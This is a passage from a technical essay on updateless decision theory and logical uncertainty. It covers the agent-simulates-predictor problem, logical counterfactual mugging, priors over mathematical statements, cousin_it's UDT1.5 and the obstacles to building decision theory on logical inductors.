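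The results are the same as before. The agent takes one box if it has the stronger axioms and Omega has the stronger oracle, and takes both if these are reversed. So oracles simplify the proofs but don't remove the problem. The agent wins only when its axioms can prove Omega's consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, two consistent systems of this kind can't each prove the other consistent.

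### Choosing before looking

In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), Nesov instead tried to help the agent by stopping it from learning the prediction too early. The paper starts from the standard proof that no program can predict every other program. If such a predictor existed, you could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Nesov calls this the *diagonal step*. The rule of playing chicken with the universe uses this step to stop an agent from proving its own decision too soon.

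To apply it here, suppose Omega predicts one box only if it can prove that the agent will take one. The agent first spends a small number of steps, *M*, trying to prove that Omega predicted one box, and takes both boxes if it succeeds. But then Omega would have proved something false, so if Omega's and the agent's axioms are sound, the agent can't find such a proof within *M* steps.

The agent may still be able to prove that *if* it takes one box, Omega will have predicted one box. That proof is enough to make a decision, so the agent can act early, after so little reasoning that even a weak Omega might be able to follow it.

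cousin_it asked whether Omega wouldn't just predict that the agent takes both. Nesov replied that *M* is tiny compared with what the agent could do, so it makes its decision long before it could have simulated Omega. Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world it should avoid predicting. Nesov thought it might avoid predicting all sorts of facts, provided it could still prove what would happen to them given each of its own choices. Nesov suggested that this might even be what it means to control an event. The post offers no proof that the agent takes one box and that Omega predicts it, and lists finding one as an open problem.

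Another participant suggested that the agent could look for every calculation in the world that provably gives the same answer as its own. If Omega's prediction is one of them, the agent would treat the prediction and its choice as a single decision. cousin_it replied that this amounts to looking for a formula that gives the payoff for each choice, and many such formulas exist. An unlucky agent might first prove a formula in which the payoff is $1,000 for either choice. It would then take both boxes, which would make the formula correct. The agent could fail this way even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

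Nesov later gave a simpler account, in which the agent may know the prediction but must not use it when choosing how to respond to it. The agent might first settle on the policy "take only the opaque box, whatever Omega predicted", and only then apply it to the prediction. This turns the problem into transparent Newcomb, which an updateless agent already wins. Omega can follow the agent's choice of policy because that choice uses no results too hard for Omega to calculate.

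Nesov was responding to a claim that an agent can't have both the benefits of information and the benefits of ignoring it, because wanting both is contradictory by definition. Nesov argued that whether an agent can have both depends on when it uses the information. If a bystander offers a side bet on what Omega predicted, the agent can use its simulation to win the bet and still ignore the simulation when choosing between the boxes.

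The agent still has to decide which information to set aside for which choice, as Martín Soto discusses in a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. An updateless agent uses its prior to judge whether letting a future action depend on a particular piece of information would do more good than harm, rather than avoiding information in general. It may decide against the dependence if other agents could exploit it. In the bargaining game, the person who writes 9 is exploiting the agent's habit of responding to predictions. The agent would do better if it had settled on writing 5 whatever it foresaw, provided that the person knew this and responded sensibly.

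One proposal, policy selection, gives the first stage to a reasoner that has run only briefly. That reasoner must still run long enough to learn that Omega rewards people who take one box.

### Is the problem fair?

A decision problem might punish everyone who doesn't choose the alphabetically first option. Defenders of functional decision theory exclude such problems as unfair, but they count Newcomb's problem as fair because Omega cares only about what you choose, not how you choose it.

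In 2018, Leong asked whether "agent simulates predictor" passes this test. Omega can predict only agents whose reasoning is simple enough for it to follow. Suppose one agent takes one box after a short argument, while another does so after simulating Omega and thinking about the result for a long time. They make the same choice, but Omega may fill the box only for the first.

cousin_it agreed that the problem doesn't seem fair in spirit. cousin_it had defined three classes of fair problems for updateless agents, which turned out to be essentially equivalent, and one of them consisted of programs that use an oracle. "Agent simulates predictor" doesn't fit any of the three. But cousin_it had not managed to define a fair class for ordinary programs without oracles, and thought that somebody might find a better definition that included it.

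Dai disagreed, and would call a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, as this problem does for bargaining. Dai also saw no reason to exclude a problem that an agent might be able to solve without doing worse on others. Leong suspected that doing well here would mean doing badly elsewhere. Dai replied that if one decision theory handles such problems and another handles the rest, an agent could first work out which kind it faces and then use the right theory. That seems correct, but a weak predictor would have to be able to follow how the agent does this, or Omega would still leave the box empty.

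Taylor pointed out that the problem looks much fairer if the agent faces Omega many times. In later rounds, both have enough computing power to know what happened in all the earlier ones. Omega can then learn how the agent behaves from its past choices, however its program is written, so the result depends only on the agent's policy.

Repetition gives the agent another reason to take one box, because its choice can influence later predictions. Two participants in a later discussion disagreed about whether that is the only reason. One thought that an agent that cares far more about the current round than about later ones should take both boxes to get the extra $1,000 now. The other asked what happens if the agent and Omega can both think before the first round, so that Omega is likely to predict even the first choice correctly. In that case, an agent that would take one box does better in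 the first round itself, so even an impatient agent should take only one.

A similar difficulty arises at the end of the series. An agent that took one box only to protect future rounds has none left to protect in the last round, so it will take both. Omega can predict this with little computing power, and leaves the box empty. The agent then has nothing to protect in the second-to-last round either, and the argument can extend back through many earlier rounds.

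The first participant doubted that such a weak predictor could be right from the start, because the agent could always simulate it and do the opposite. The second replied that the agent could do this but had no reason to. They agreed more on how an agent might learn to win. Over many rounds, it could discover that Omega treats it well whenever it takes one box and avoids running any program that needs more computation than Omega can follow. It would then stop simulating Omega, because doing so costs it money.

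### A gain in this world or in another

"Agent simulates predictor" and logical counterfactual mugging both reward an agent for choosing as if it hadn't done a calculation. In the terms of Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness*, the first problem is all-upside, like Leong's game, and the second is mixed-upside. In the first, an agent that leaves its simulation out of the decision gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 in the real world, whatever odds it had assigned. An agent that pays in the mugging can justify its policy only by its earlier odds.

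A commenter objected that the gain goes to a different possible self in both problems. If the agent has run Omega's program and found that Omega predicted it would take both boxes, the opaque box is empty, and taking it alone would yield nothing. The commenter thought the problems differ because an agent in the boxes problem can prevent this situation. If it would take only the opaque box even after finding that Omega predicted both, Omega would not have predicted both. In the mugging, the digit is even whatever the agent does. Demski agreed, and added that choosing a policy rules out some possible situations in both problems, but this is certain to be an improvement in the boxes problem and is a gamble in the mugging.

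Demski roughly wants the all-upside kind of updatelessness, and doubts that the mixed-upside kind still works under logical uncertainty. In the mugging, the agent has to be ignorant enough to pay but not so ignorant that it fails to understand the game and acts randomly. There seems to be no natural place to draw this line. In Demski's example, the mugging depends on whether a large, random-looking number is prime, and it is unclear how many quick primality tests the agent should take into account.

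The answer can decide whether the agent pays. Suppose the number has a thousand digits, and Omega pays $10,000 if it is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. Before any tests, the chance that it is prime is about 1 in 2,300, so the policy of paying is worth about −$96. If the agent has ruled out every factor below a million, the chance rises to just over 1% and the policy is worth about $8. If it then finds that the number isn't prime, the policy is worth −$100. An agent that fixes its policy at the first or last of these stages will refuse to pay, and one that fixes it in between will pay. In the boxes problem, the agent only has to recognise the better policy and doesn't have to choose among such odds.

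Some proposals already get the first kind without the second. Demski mentions asymptotic decision theory, which is built around long sequences of similar problems. Demski doubts that any natural theory would do the reverse, paying in the mugging but taking both boxes here. The best approach might therefore combine one mechanism that handles all-upside cases perfectly with another that offers weaker guarantees in the mugging. *Doubts about Updatelessness* similarly questions fully general updatelessness, but not the partial version that policy selection provides.

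Another commenter thought that settling for only one kind was a waste of time, because reflective consistency also requires the mixed-upside kind, and an AI would soon abandon any theory without it. Demski accepted that this was awkward, but replied that reflective consistency and logical uncertainty might be incompatible. In that case, researchers would have to work out what people had wanted from reflective consistency and look for another way to get it.

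The mugging is also harder than the boxes problem for an agent that relies on proofs. A commenter described a version in which the agent can find short proofs, Omega can find medium-length ones, and only a long proof settles the digit, so Omega can simulate the agent but can't calculate the digit. Unlike the proof-based agent that always refused, this one looks for proofs of what each action yields if the digit is even and if it is odd, and adds the two amounts.

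The agent can easily prove that paying yields −$100 if the digit is even and $10,000 if it is odd, a total of $9,900. It can't work out what refusing yields. Omega gives the prize to any agent it can prove would pay if the digit is even. If a medium-length proof existed that the digit is odd, Omega could prove this about every agent, because anything follows from a false condition, and agents that refuse would get the prize too. No such proof exists, but the agent can't prove that. The agent pays only because paying is the one action whose results it can prove.

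The commenter concluded that an agent too weak to calculate the digit is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to calculate. Demski replied that the agent could still make a good guess, based on experience with similar problems or cryptographers' assumptions about which calculations are hard. To use such a guess, the agent would need probabilities for mathematical statements as well as proofs.

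## What could a prior over mathematical statements look like?

To guess whether a digit is odd or a calculation is hard, an agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements. Those probabilities have to be consistent with each other in some sense, and logicians worked out a strict standard for this decades before anyone proposed updateless agents.

The standard is coherence, which Yuan's conditions describe. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) defines it relative to a chosen set of axioms. Anything the axioms prove gets probability 1, and if two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Gaifman showed in *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964) that every coherent assignment is equivalent to a probability distribution over theories that are consistent and complete, meaning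 they contain either each sentence or its negation. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the theories that contain it.

### Building a theory at random

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a way to set up such a lottery that Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found. The process starts with a theory that has no axioms and goes through all the sentences of the language in turn. If the theory so far proves or refutes a sentence, the process skips it. Otherwise, it adds either the sentence or its negation at random. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) describes a similar process that draws the sentences at random, short ones more often, and discards any that contradict the ones already chosen.

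Suppose there are only three sentences. The first contains enough of the axioms of arithmetic to carry out any calculation. The second is that the 10,000th digit of pi is even, and the third is that Omega's coin landed heads. We take them in that order and pick true or false at even odds whenever there is a choice.

Half of the weight goes to theories that accept the axioms, which prove that the digit is 8. In theories that deny the axioms, "plus" and "times" are symbols with no fixed meaning, so the digit could be even or odd and the weight splits again.

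| Axioms of arithmetic | Digit is even | Coin landed heads | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 1/4 |
| True | True | False | 1/4 |
| False | True | True | 1/8 |
| False | True | False | 1/8 |
| False | False | True | 1/8 |
| False | False | False | 1/8 |

The digit is even with probability 3/4. An agent that accepts arithmetic has to condition on the axioms, so it keeps only the first two rows and doubles their weights so that they add up to 1. The coin still has a probability of 1/2, but the digit is now certain to be even.

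The order of the sentences changes some of these figures. If you start with the digit, even and odd get one half each. A theory with an odd digit then can't include the axioms, while one with an even digit includes them half the time, so the axioms get a probability of only 1/4. But conditional on the axioms, the digit is still certain to be even, because no consistent theory contains both the axioms and an odd digit. Conditioning on the axioms also settles every other digit of pi and the result of any calculation that finishes, although the agent hasn't done any of the calculations.

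If an updateless agent decides using the weights it had before it accepted arithmetic, when the digit still had a 1/4 chance of being odd, it gives weight to theories in which the laws of arithmetic fail. In those theories, it can't assume that $10,000 is more than $100.

### Approximating the prior

No program can run either process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a theory is consistent. Demski's program approximates the probability of a sentence by building one random theory after another, stopping each when it contains the sentence or its negation. In round *t*, it spends time *t* looking for a contradiction after each addition, and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. The share of rounds that end with the sentence rather than its negation approaches the right probability.

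In an early round, the program might add "the digit is odd" to the axioms of arithmetic without finding the contradiction. If you stop it there, the digit is still uncertain, which is what a logically updateless agent needs. But the probability at that stage may not be sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a program could give a statement any probability until it found a proof, and still be coherent in the limit.

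They therefore ask for a stronger guarantee. Suppose there is a fast way to write out a sequence of provable statements whose proofs are extremely long. On its *n*th round, their modified version of Demski's program gives the *n*th statement a probability that approaches 1 as *n* grows, even though it may be nowhere near finding the proof. This guarantee is still only about the long run, so a single digit of pi could get a poor estimate for a long time.

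Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, construct a coherent prior over arithmetic that a program can approach in the limit, and show that their method can't do better. You can never tell how close the program's current figure is to the right probability, or even whether it is too high or too low.

Demski's prior also doesn't learn general laws well. However many cases of a law the agent sees, its probability for the law need not approach 1. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and colleagues wanted a prior that could confirm general laws. They give weights to interpretations, each of which fixes what all the symbols refer to. A sentence's probability is the total weight of the interpretations that make it true.

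Such priors rely on the *Gaifman condition*, which requires the probability of "every number has this property" to be the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that the first *n* numbers have it. Mercier and colleagues prove that a coherent prior that accepts the axioms of arithmetic and meets this condition must give probability 1 to every truth about the whole numbers, including those the axioms can't prove. Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no program can even approximate the prior that Hutter and colleagues proposed, as *Logical Induction* (2016) notes.

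### Coherence for limited reasoners

The alternative is to relax the coherence requirement. Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) takes up Savage's complaint about bets on a remote digit of pi, and proposes replacing what is logically possible with what is possible as far as a particular person knows. You can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing everything that follows from them, so an odd digit remains possible for you until you work out that the digit is even. Your probabilities only have to add up across the possibilities still open to you.

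This fits the usual argument for coherence, which is that a bookmaker can offer an incoherent person a set of bets that is certain to lose. To exploit someone who gives even odds on the digit, the bookmaker would have to know the digit. Hacking's proposal therefore allows an agent to be uncertain about the digit, but it doesn't determine what odds the agent should give. It also lets the agent drop a possibility after doing the calculation, so the agent would need a further reason to stay updateless about the result.

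*Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013) describes a more definite version from a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A mathematician with a finite memory can hold only a certain set of sentences in mind, and must give two equivalent sentences the same probability only if the whole proof of their equivalence can be written using sentences in that set. A digit stays uncertain if the proof of its value needs sentences outside the set. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* describes a similar scheme of Christiano's, which starts by giving shorter sentences higher numbers, then changes the numbers as little as possible to meet some consistency conditions that a program can check quickly.

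Another goal of the workshop was a prior that handles statistics sensibly, and Christiano noticed that Demski's prior does not. Suppose there are 10¹⁰⁰ unrelated statements and you learn that exactly 90% of them are true. You would expect each to have a probability of about 0.9. Demski's process instead makes each statement true or false at even odds until it has used up all the false ones. By then it has assigned about 2 × 10⁹⁹ statements, half of them false, and it must make the rest true. It tends to reach statements with short descriptions first, so those keep a probability of about one half.

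This could matter for logical coins, since Omega may well pick a digit that is easy to describe. If you know that a tenth of the digits of pi are 7, you should give "the 10,000th digit is 7" a probability of about one tenth, but a process like Demski's might give it nearly one half. The problem doesn't arise with parity, where one half is the right answer. Hahn lists several possible remedies, but the participants hadn't fully worked out any of them.

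### Theories that contain a contradiction

At the workshop that cousin_it wrote about, held that September, cousin_it, Christiano and the others wanted a prior over theories that might be inconsistent without their creators knowing it. For example, you could add either "the billionth digit of pi is even" or "the billionth digit of pi is odd" to the axioms of arithmetic. One of the resulting theories is inconsistent, but you don't know which if you can't compute the digit.

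The participants began with the process of Fallenstein and Christiano, but required only *local consistency*, meaning that a theory has no short proof of a contradiction. This process can get stuck. Suppose "short" means at most 1,000 lines, and that adding either a sentence A or its negation to the theory leads to a contradiction in 700 lines. Together the two proofs show that the theory was already inconsistent, but the combined proof is about 1,400 lines long, so the theory still counted as locally consistent. The process now can't add either A or its negation. The participants considered adjusting the earlier probabilities, but the probability of a statement might then keep moving up and down forever.

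Next, they tried to give each theory a *quality* between 0 and 1. The quality of a complete theory is the probability that it passes a local consistency check drawn at random from a long list, where each check has some chance of being drawn. A theory that fails checks with a total probability of 3% therefore has a quality of 0.97, and consistent theories have a quality of 1. The quality of a statement is that of the highest-quality theory containing it.

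Omega also needs to know what would follow if a digit were different, so they defined "if A were true, B would be true" to hold when "A and B" has the same quality as A. The idea is that the most consistent theory containing A should also contain B. But this definition gives contradictory answers about Con(PA), the statement that the axioms of Peano arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, you can add either Con(PA) or its negation to those axioms without contradiction. Both theories have a quality of 1, so the definition implies that if the axioms were true, Con(PA) would be true, and also that it would be false. Omega would have the same trouble whenever two opposite answers were equally consistent.

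### Drawing proofs at random

The attempt that worked began with the spurious proofs that make an agent take $5 instead of $10. These proofs usually have to simulate the agent first, while a natural proof only has to follow the world program, which suggests trusting short proofs more than long ones. A proof's credibility has to depend on its length relative to the other relevant proofs, because in a complicated problem all of them may be long.

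One way to build a prior is to draw proofs at random, with shorter proofs more likely, and discard the invalid ones. Each valid proof of "X implies Y" is an arrow from X to Y. The probability that an action yields a certain utility is the share of arrows that end at that utility, among all arrows from that action to statements about utility. For each action, these shares add up to 1. For the action that the agent actually takes, a consistent theory proves only one utility, which gets all of the probability.

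For example, the prior could measure proofs in bits and halve the chance of drawing a proof for each extra bit. If there are two proofs, one natural and one spurious, and the spurious one is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the probability. Mathematicians reason somewhat similarly when they become less confident in a conjecture after trying a couple of obvious proofs that fail.

The method still works if the theory is inconsistent, because it only counts proofs. You can therefore pool the arrows from a weighted set of theories, some of them inconsistent. An agent that used these probabilities to choose an action would pay in the mugging but fail the straight-bet test. To fix this, cousin_it borrowed an idea from a version of the updateless theory that Dai called UDT2, in which the agent chooses the next program to run instead of an action. cousin_it called the result UDT1.5 rather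 than giving it a whole version number, because it might be wrong.

The agent is a program A, and the world is a program U that contains A and returns a utility. The designer supplies theories T₁, T₂ and so on, with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. The agent then does the following:

1. It considers programs B that it could run.
2. For each one, it estimates the probability of each possible utility *u* by drawing theories according to their weights and drawing valid proofs from them.
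3. It looks for the program with the highest expected utility, runs that program and returns the result.

Let *p*ᵢ(B, *u*) be the chance that a random valid proof in Tᵢ proves "if A runs B, then U() = *u*". The probability in step 2 is

P(U() = *u* | A runs B) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(B, *u*) ÷ Σᵢ Σᵥ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(B, *v*).

The numerator covers the proofs that give the utility *u*, and the denominator covers the proofs that give any utility *v*. The expected utility of running B is the sum of *u* × P(U() = *u* | A runs B) over all *u*. The agent can estimate these probabilities as precisely as it likes from a finite number of proofs. If it makes an observation before choosing, it passes the observation to B, so choosing B means choosing a policy.

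### Two theories and two games

Let T₁ be arithmetic plus "the 10,000th digit of pi is even" and T₂ be arithmetic plus "the 10,000th digit of pi is odd", each with weight one half. If the digit is odd, Omega predicts by Nesov's method, which is to edit the agent's program so that any calculation of the digit gives "even". The table compares three programs, using the shortest proofs in each theory.

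| Program | Mugging, T₁ | Mugging, T₂ | Average | Straight bet, T₁ | Straight bet, T₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree at once | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse at once | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate, then agree only if the digit is odd | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | +$10,000 | +$5,000 |

In the mugging, the agent runs the program that agrees at once, so it hands over $100. In the straight bet, it runs the program that calculates the digit, finds that it is 8, and declines, as it should. The proofs behind the table don't include this calculation. In T₂, for instance, the assumption that the digit is odd immediately implies that the calculating program will find an odd digit and accept the bet.

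UDT1.5 therefore passes both tests, but this depends partly on how the world program describes Omega. Suppose that when the digit is odd, Omega runs the agent's program without editing it. T₂ then has a short proof that the calculating program finds an odd digit and agrees to pay, which wins the prize. Calculating first is now worth $5,000 in the mugging as well, so the agent calculates, finds that the digit is even and refuses to pay. UDT1.5 gives the agent a way to weigh mathematical possibilities, but someone still has to decide what Omega holds fixed.

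The averages also assume that the relevant proofs are equally likely in both theories. The formula pools all the proofs before it works out the shares, so a theory with longer proofs counts for less. Suppose each extra bit halves a proof's probability and the only relevant proof about paying is one bit longer in T₂ than in T₁. T₂ then gets a third of the probability instead of half, and paying is worth about $3,267. If the proof is seven bits longer, T₂ gets 1/129, paying is worth about −$22, and the agent refuses. Even writing "10,000" instead of "100" might lengthen a proof by a few bits. A different formula could avoid this by working out the shares within each theory first and then averaging them by the designer's weights.

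### How far can short proofs be trusted?

An inconsistent theory proves every statement. The LessWrong entry *Logical Uncertainty* uses a bet on the googolth (10¹⁰⁰th) digit of pi to show the trouble this could cause. The false claim about whether the digit is even or odd implies that you will win a billion dollars, and you give that claim a probability of one half, so it seems that you should pay up to $500 million for any bet on the digit.

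T₂ has the same flaw, since it also proves that refusing Omega yields a billion dollars. But that proof has to calculate the 10,000th digit, find that it is 8 and use the contradiction, whereas the natural proof that refusing yields nothing only has to follow the world program. If the billion-dollar proof were only 20 bits longer than the natural one, it would still add about $480 to the apparent value of refusing. Writing out the calculation takes far more than 20 bits, so the effect is negligible for this digit. In a theory that says 2 + 2 = 5, a contradiction takes so few steps to derive that absurd proofs may be about as short as natural ones, and the probabilities mean very little.

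This limit partly matches how people reason. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* notes that a mathematician could say a fair amount about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, presumably because the real proof is so long. But the post also mentions an exception. Before Bertrand Russell found his paradox, mathematicians worked with a set theory that has a short proof of a contradiction, and most of their reasoning was still sensible. A measure based on the shortest proof can't take into account that they hadn't noticed the contradiction.

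Short proofs can mislead even when the axioms are consistent. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, the short proof works backwards from an action to its cause and gives the wrong payoff. UDT1.5 would give such a proof more weight because it is short. In the notes, cousin_it presents the preference for short proofs as an intuition about which proofs are natural, and doesn't prove that it always picks the right ones.

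Proof lengths also don't naturally behave like probabilities. *Counterfactual Induction* values statements in impossible worlds by how hard they are to disprove, and considers four events of which exactly one must happen. There are four statements of the form "one of these three events will happen", and each can have a value of about one half, for a total of about 2. Their probabilities would have to add up to 3, because each event appears in three of the statements. UDT1.5 avoids this conflict by dividing by the total for each program, so that the probabilities of the different utilities add up to 1, but this doesn't make its probabilities for other mathematical statements consistent with each other.

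The designer still has to choose the theories and their weights. cousin_it says only that UDT1.5 solves the mugging "given a suitable prior". If the designer gives T₂ a weight below 1/101, or uses ordinary arithmetic as the only theory, the agent refuses to pay.

Two theories are enough for one digit, but if Omega might use any of a hundred digits as the coin, the agent would need 2¹⁰⁰ theories to cover every combination of parities. It would also need weights for questions that its designer never thought of. The processes of Demski and of Fallenstein and Christiano cover every sentence automatically, but they do this by ruling out the inconsistent theories that UDT1.5 needs. Instead of writing the weights by hand, a designer could look for an algorithm that learns them, as logical inductors are meant to do.

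## Do logical inductors supply the missing prior?

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises those probabilities as proofs come in. Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced the idea in *Logical Induction*. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, offers it as one way to assign something like probabilities to statements that nobody has proved or disproved. An updateless agent needs such probabilities for any digit that Omega might use. The agent also has to keep acting on them after calculating the digit, and logical inductors help much less with that.

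### A market in mathematical statements

The paper treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents for "the 10,000th digit of pi is even" means a probability of one half. The algorithm publishes new prices every day. A separate program called the *deductive process* keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. On day *n*, for example, it might list everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most *n* characters.

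A *trader* is a program that takes the day number *n* and the history of prices and returns orders to buy or sell shares at the published prices. Its running time can grow no faster than a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, which limits what it can compute.

To assess a trader, you value its shares in every way consistent with the sentences proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if, over time, these valuations have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

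Suppose a market prices "the 10,000th digit of pi is even" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. A proof appears on day 100, when the trader has spent $50. That is the most it could have lost, because its shares could have been worthless until then. After the proof, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents on each new share. This market isn't a logical inductor, because the trader can keep gaining without limit while risking only a limited sum.

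The logical induction criterion is much weaker than coherence. As Yuan explains, it rules out only efficient strategies that make unlimited money without taking unlimited risks. Someone who knows a digit can still win a little money from a logical inductor.

This is enough to produce sensible odds on digits of pi. Take a list of digits so far along that the market must price them long before the deductive process can settle them. Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for "this digit is a 7", though only a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader can sell one share for each digit, receiving 30 cents and paying out $1 a tenth of the time, for an average gain of 20 cents per share. If it keeps its bets small enough to survive an unlucky run of 7s, it can exploit the market. If the price were well below 10 cents, another trader could profit by buying. The price must therefore approach 10 cents.

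The result assumes that no efficient method, including one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out digits among which 7 is more or less common than among the rest. If such a method existed, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to adjust. On the same assumption, the price of "this digit is even" approaches 50 cents, which gives the 50/50 odds that Nesov's puzzle needs. The prices of "even" and "odd" also approach a total of $1, including for digits that nobody has calculated.

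It isn't obvious that any algorithm can meet the criterion, because the prices depend on the traders and the traders respond to the prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader buys below 50 cents and sells at any other price, there is no price at which it stops trading. The paper avoids this by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. In a comment on Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham explains that the algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one large trader and finds prices at which it makes no bets. The large trader can't exploit those prices, so none of the smaller ones can either, because if one could, the large trader could too.

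### No earlier state to return to

The first example shows why a logical inductor isn't updateless. Under the logical induction criterion, it can't keep even odds on a digit forever once a proof has settled that digit, but an agent has to act on those odds to pay Omega. The agent would therefore need to go back to an earlier set of prices.

An ordinary Bayesian agent can easily go back to its prior. Its beliefs today are that prior conditioned on everything it has observed, and the prior already contains a probability for each thing it might observe. A logical inductor works out a new set of prices each day, taking more traders into account and giving them more time to calculate, rather than conditioning yesterday's prices. The price of a claim about a digit may go from 50 cents to nearly $1 because a trader has finished a calculation. Garrabrant writes in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical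 Inductor Decision Theory* that an inductor's beliefs don't look like Bayesian beliefs, where you can go back to your prior.

The agent could save the prices from some early day and use them as a prior. But the algorithm in *Logical Induction* gives only a finite number of sentences a price above zero on any day. Suppose that on day 10 it hasn't reached sentences about the 10,000th digit. "Even" and "odd" are then both priced at 0, and the policy of paying is worth 0 × 10,000 − 0 × 100 = $0, the same as refusing. The agent can't easily add the missing sentences afterwards. Traders' orders may depend on any of the prices, so the algorithm has to find all of a day's prices together.

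Even the probabilities an inductor has assigned may be inconsistent with each other. In the paper's hypothetical example, an inductor on day 17 assigns 1% to a sentence B but 12% to "A and B". The usual formula then puts the probability of A given B at 1,200%. The paper caps such figures at 100%, which keeps them in range but doesn't make them reasonable.

The criterion doesn't require any particular day's prices to be sensible, since all its guarantees are about the long run. You could set every price to 0 on day 23 and leave the other days alone, and the market would still be a logical inductor. This hardly matters to an agent that always uses the latest prices, but an updateless agent that had chosen day 23's prices as its prior would have to keep using them.

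Conditioning the latest prices on the wrong parity doesn't help either. Once the price of "the digit is odd" has fallen to 0, the paper's definition sets every probability conditional on it to 1. So, conditional on the digit being odd, "the agent pays" and "the agent refuses" both have probability 1.

### The hidden bit

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a game in which this inability to go back costs an agent money. In each round, the agent takes either $5 or $10, using a logical inductor to estimate what it will gain from each choice. The agent also experiments by making any choice to which the inductor gives a probability below some small number ε. This stops a rich trader from betting forever on a choice that the agent never makes.

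Experimenting creates other problems besides the risk that one bad action might be disastrous. Suppose the agent also gets a bonus of $100 times the probability that its own inductor assigns to its taking the $5. If it always took the $5, it would end up with nearly $105 a round. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will experiment, so the bonus is the same whether an experiment leads to the $5 or the $10. The agent therefore learns that taking the $10 always earns it $5 more, and settles on the $10. The bonus then almost disappears, and the agent gets little more than $10 a round.

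Garrabrant then replaces the agent's inductor with a much more powerful predictor that can foresee the experiments. The predictor lacks only one piece of information. Each round has a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the agent sees before choosing but the predictor doesn't learn until much later. Let *A* be the amount that the agent takes, *b* the bit, and *q* the probability that the predictor gives to the agent's taking the $5 if the bit is 0. Apart from a scaling factor, the agent receives

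*A* + 100 × *b* × *q*.

It therefore gets the bonus only when the bit is 1, but the size of the bonus depends on what it would have done if the bit had been 0. The table compares its four policies, assuming the predictor is always right.

| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take the $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
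| Take the $10 on 0 and the $5 on 1 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

The best policy is to take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1, but the agent learns to take the $10 almost every time. Whichever bit it sees, the $10 is worth $5 more. On 1, its choice can't change what it would have done on 0, so the bonus is fixed. On 0, there is no bonus. Both comparisons are correct, and more experience only confirms them. The agent gives up an average of $47.50 a round to avoid losing $5 in half the rounds.

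The agent would do better if it couldn't see the bit. Taking the $5 would then be worth 5 + 0.5 × 100 = $55 on average, and taking the $10 would be worth $10. Because the predictor foresees the experiments, the bonus would depend on which amount the agent was going to take, so the agent could learn to take the $5.

The hidden-bit problem has the same structure as counterfactual mugging. If the bit is 0, the agent has to give up $5 for the sake of a bonus it would have received if the bit were 1. *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls this kind of problem mixed-upside. The version in which the agent's own inductor sets the bonus is all-upside, and the agent does badly there too.

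The axioms of arithmetic don't determine the bit, so it isn't a logical coin. A Bayesian updateless agent would give 0 and 1 even odds, choose the best policy in the table, and average $57.50. The agent with the inductor has given up this ordinary updatelessness in exchange for being able to reason about mathematics it hasn't worked out. Garrabrant didn't know how to combine the two.

Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. If you sometimes have secrets to keep, it may be worth behaving the same way when you have none, even if this has some social drawbacks, so that your behavior never reveals when you do. Poker players face this problem constantly. The agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because before it sees the bit, it would want to commit to taking the $5 on 0.

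### An inductor that receives no theorems

Garrabrant had tried to supply a prior with *universal inductors*. A universal inductor is a logical inductor whose deductive process never proves anything. Each day, it gives a probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. Each place in the string can stand for a mathematical sentence, with 1 for true and 0 for false. To find its probabilities for arithmetic, you condition on the theorems of arithmetic having 1s in their places.

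*Logical Induction* contains two results that make this plausible. Conditioning a logical inductor on further sentences produces a logical inductor for the larger theory. You can also condition on all the axioms of Peano arithmetic, although there are infinitely many, because the paper proves that the limiting prices give any consistent, computable list of axioms a positive probability of all being true. If an inductor instead gave each axiom independent even odds, their joint probability would be zero.

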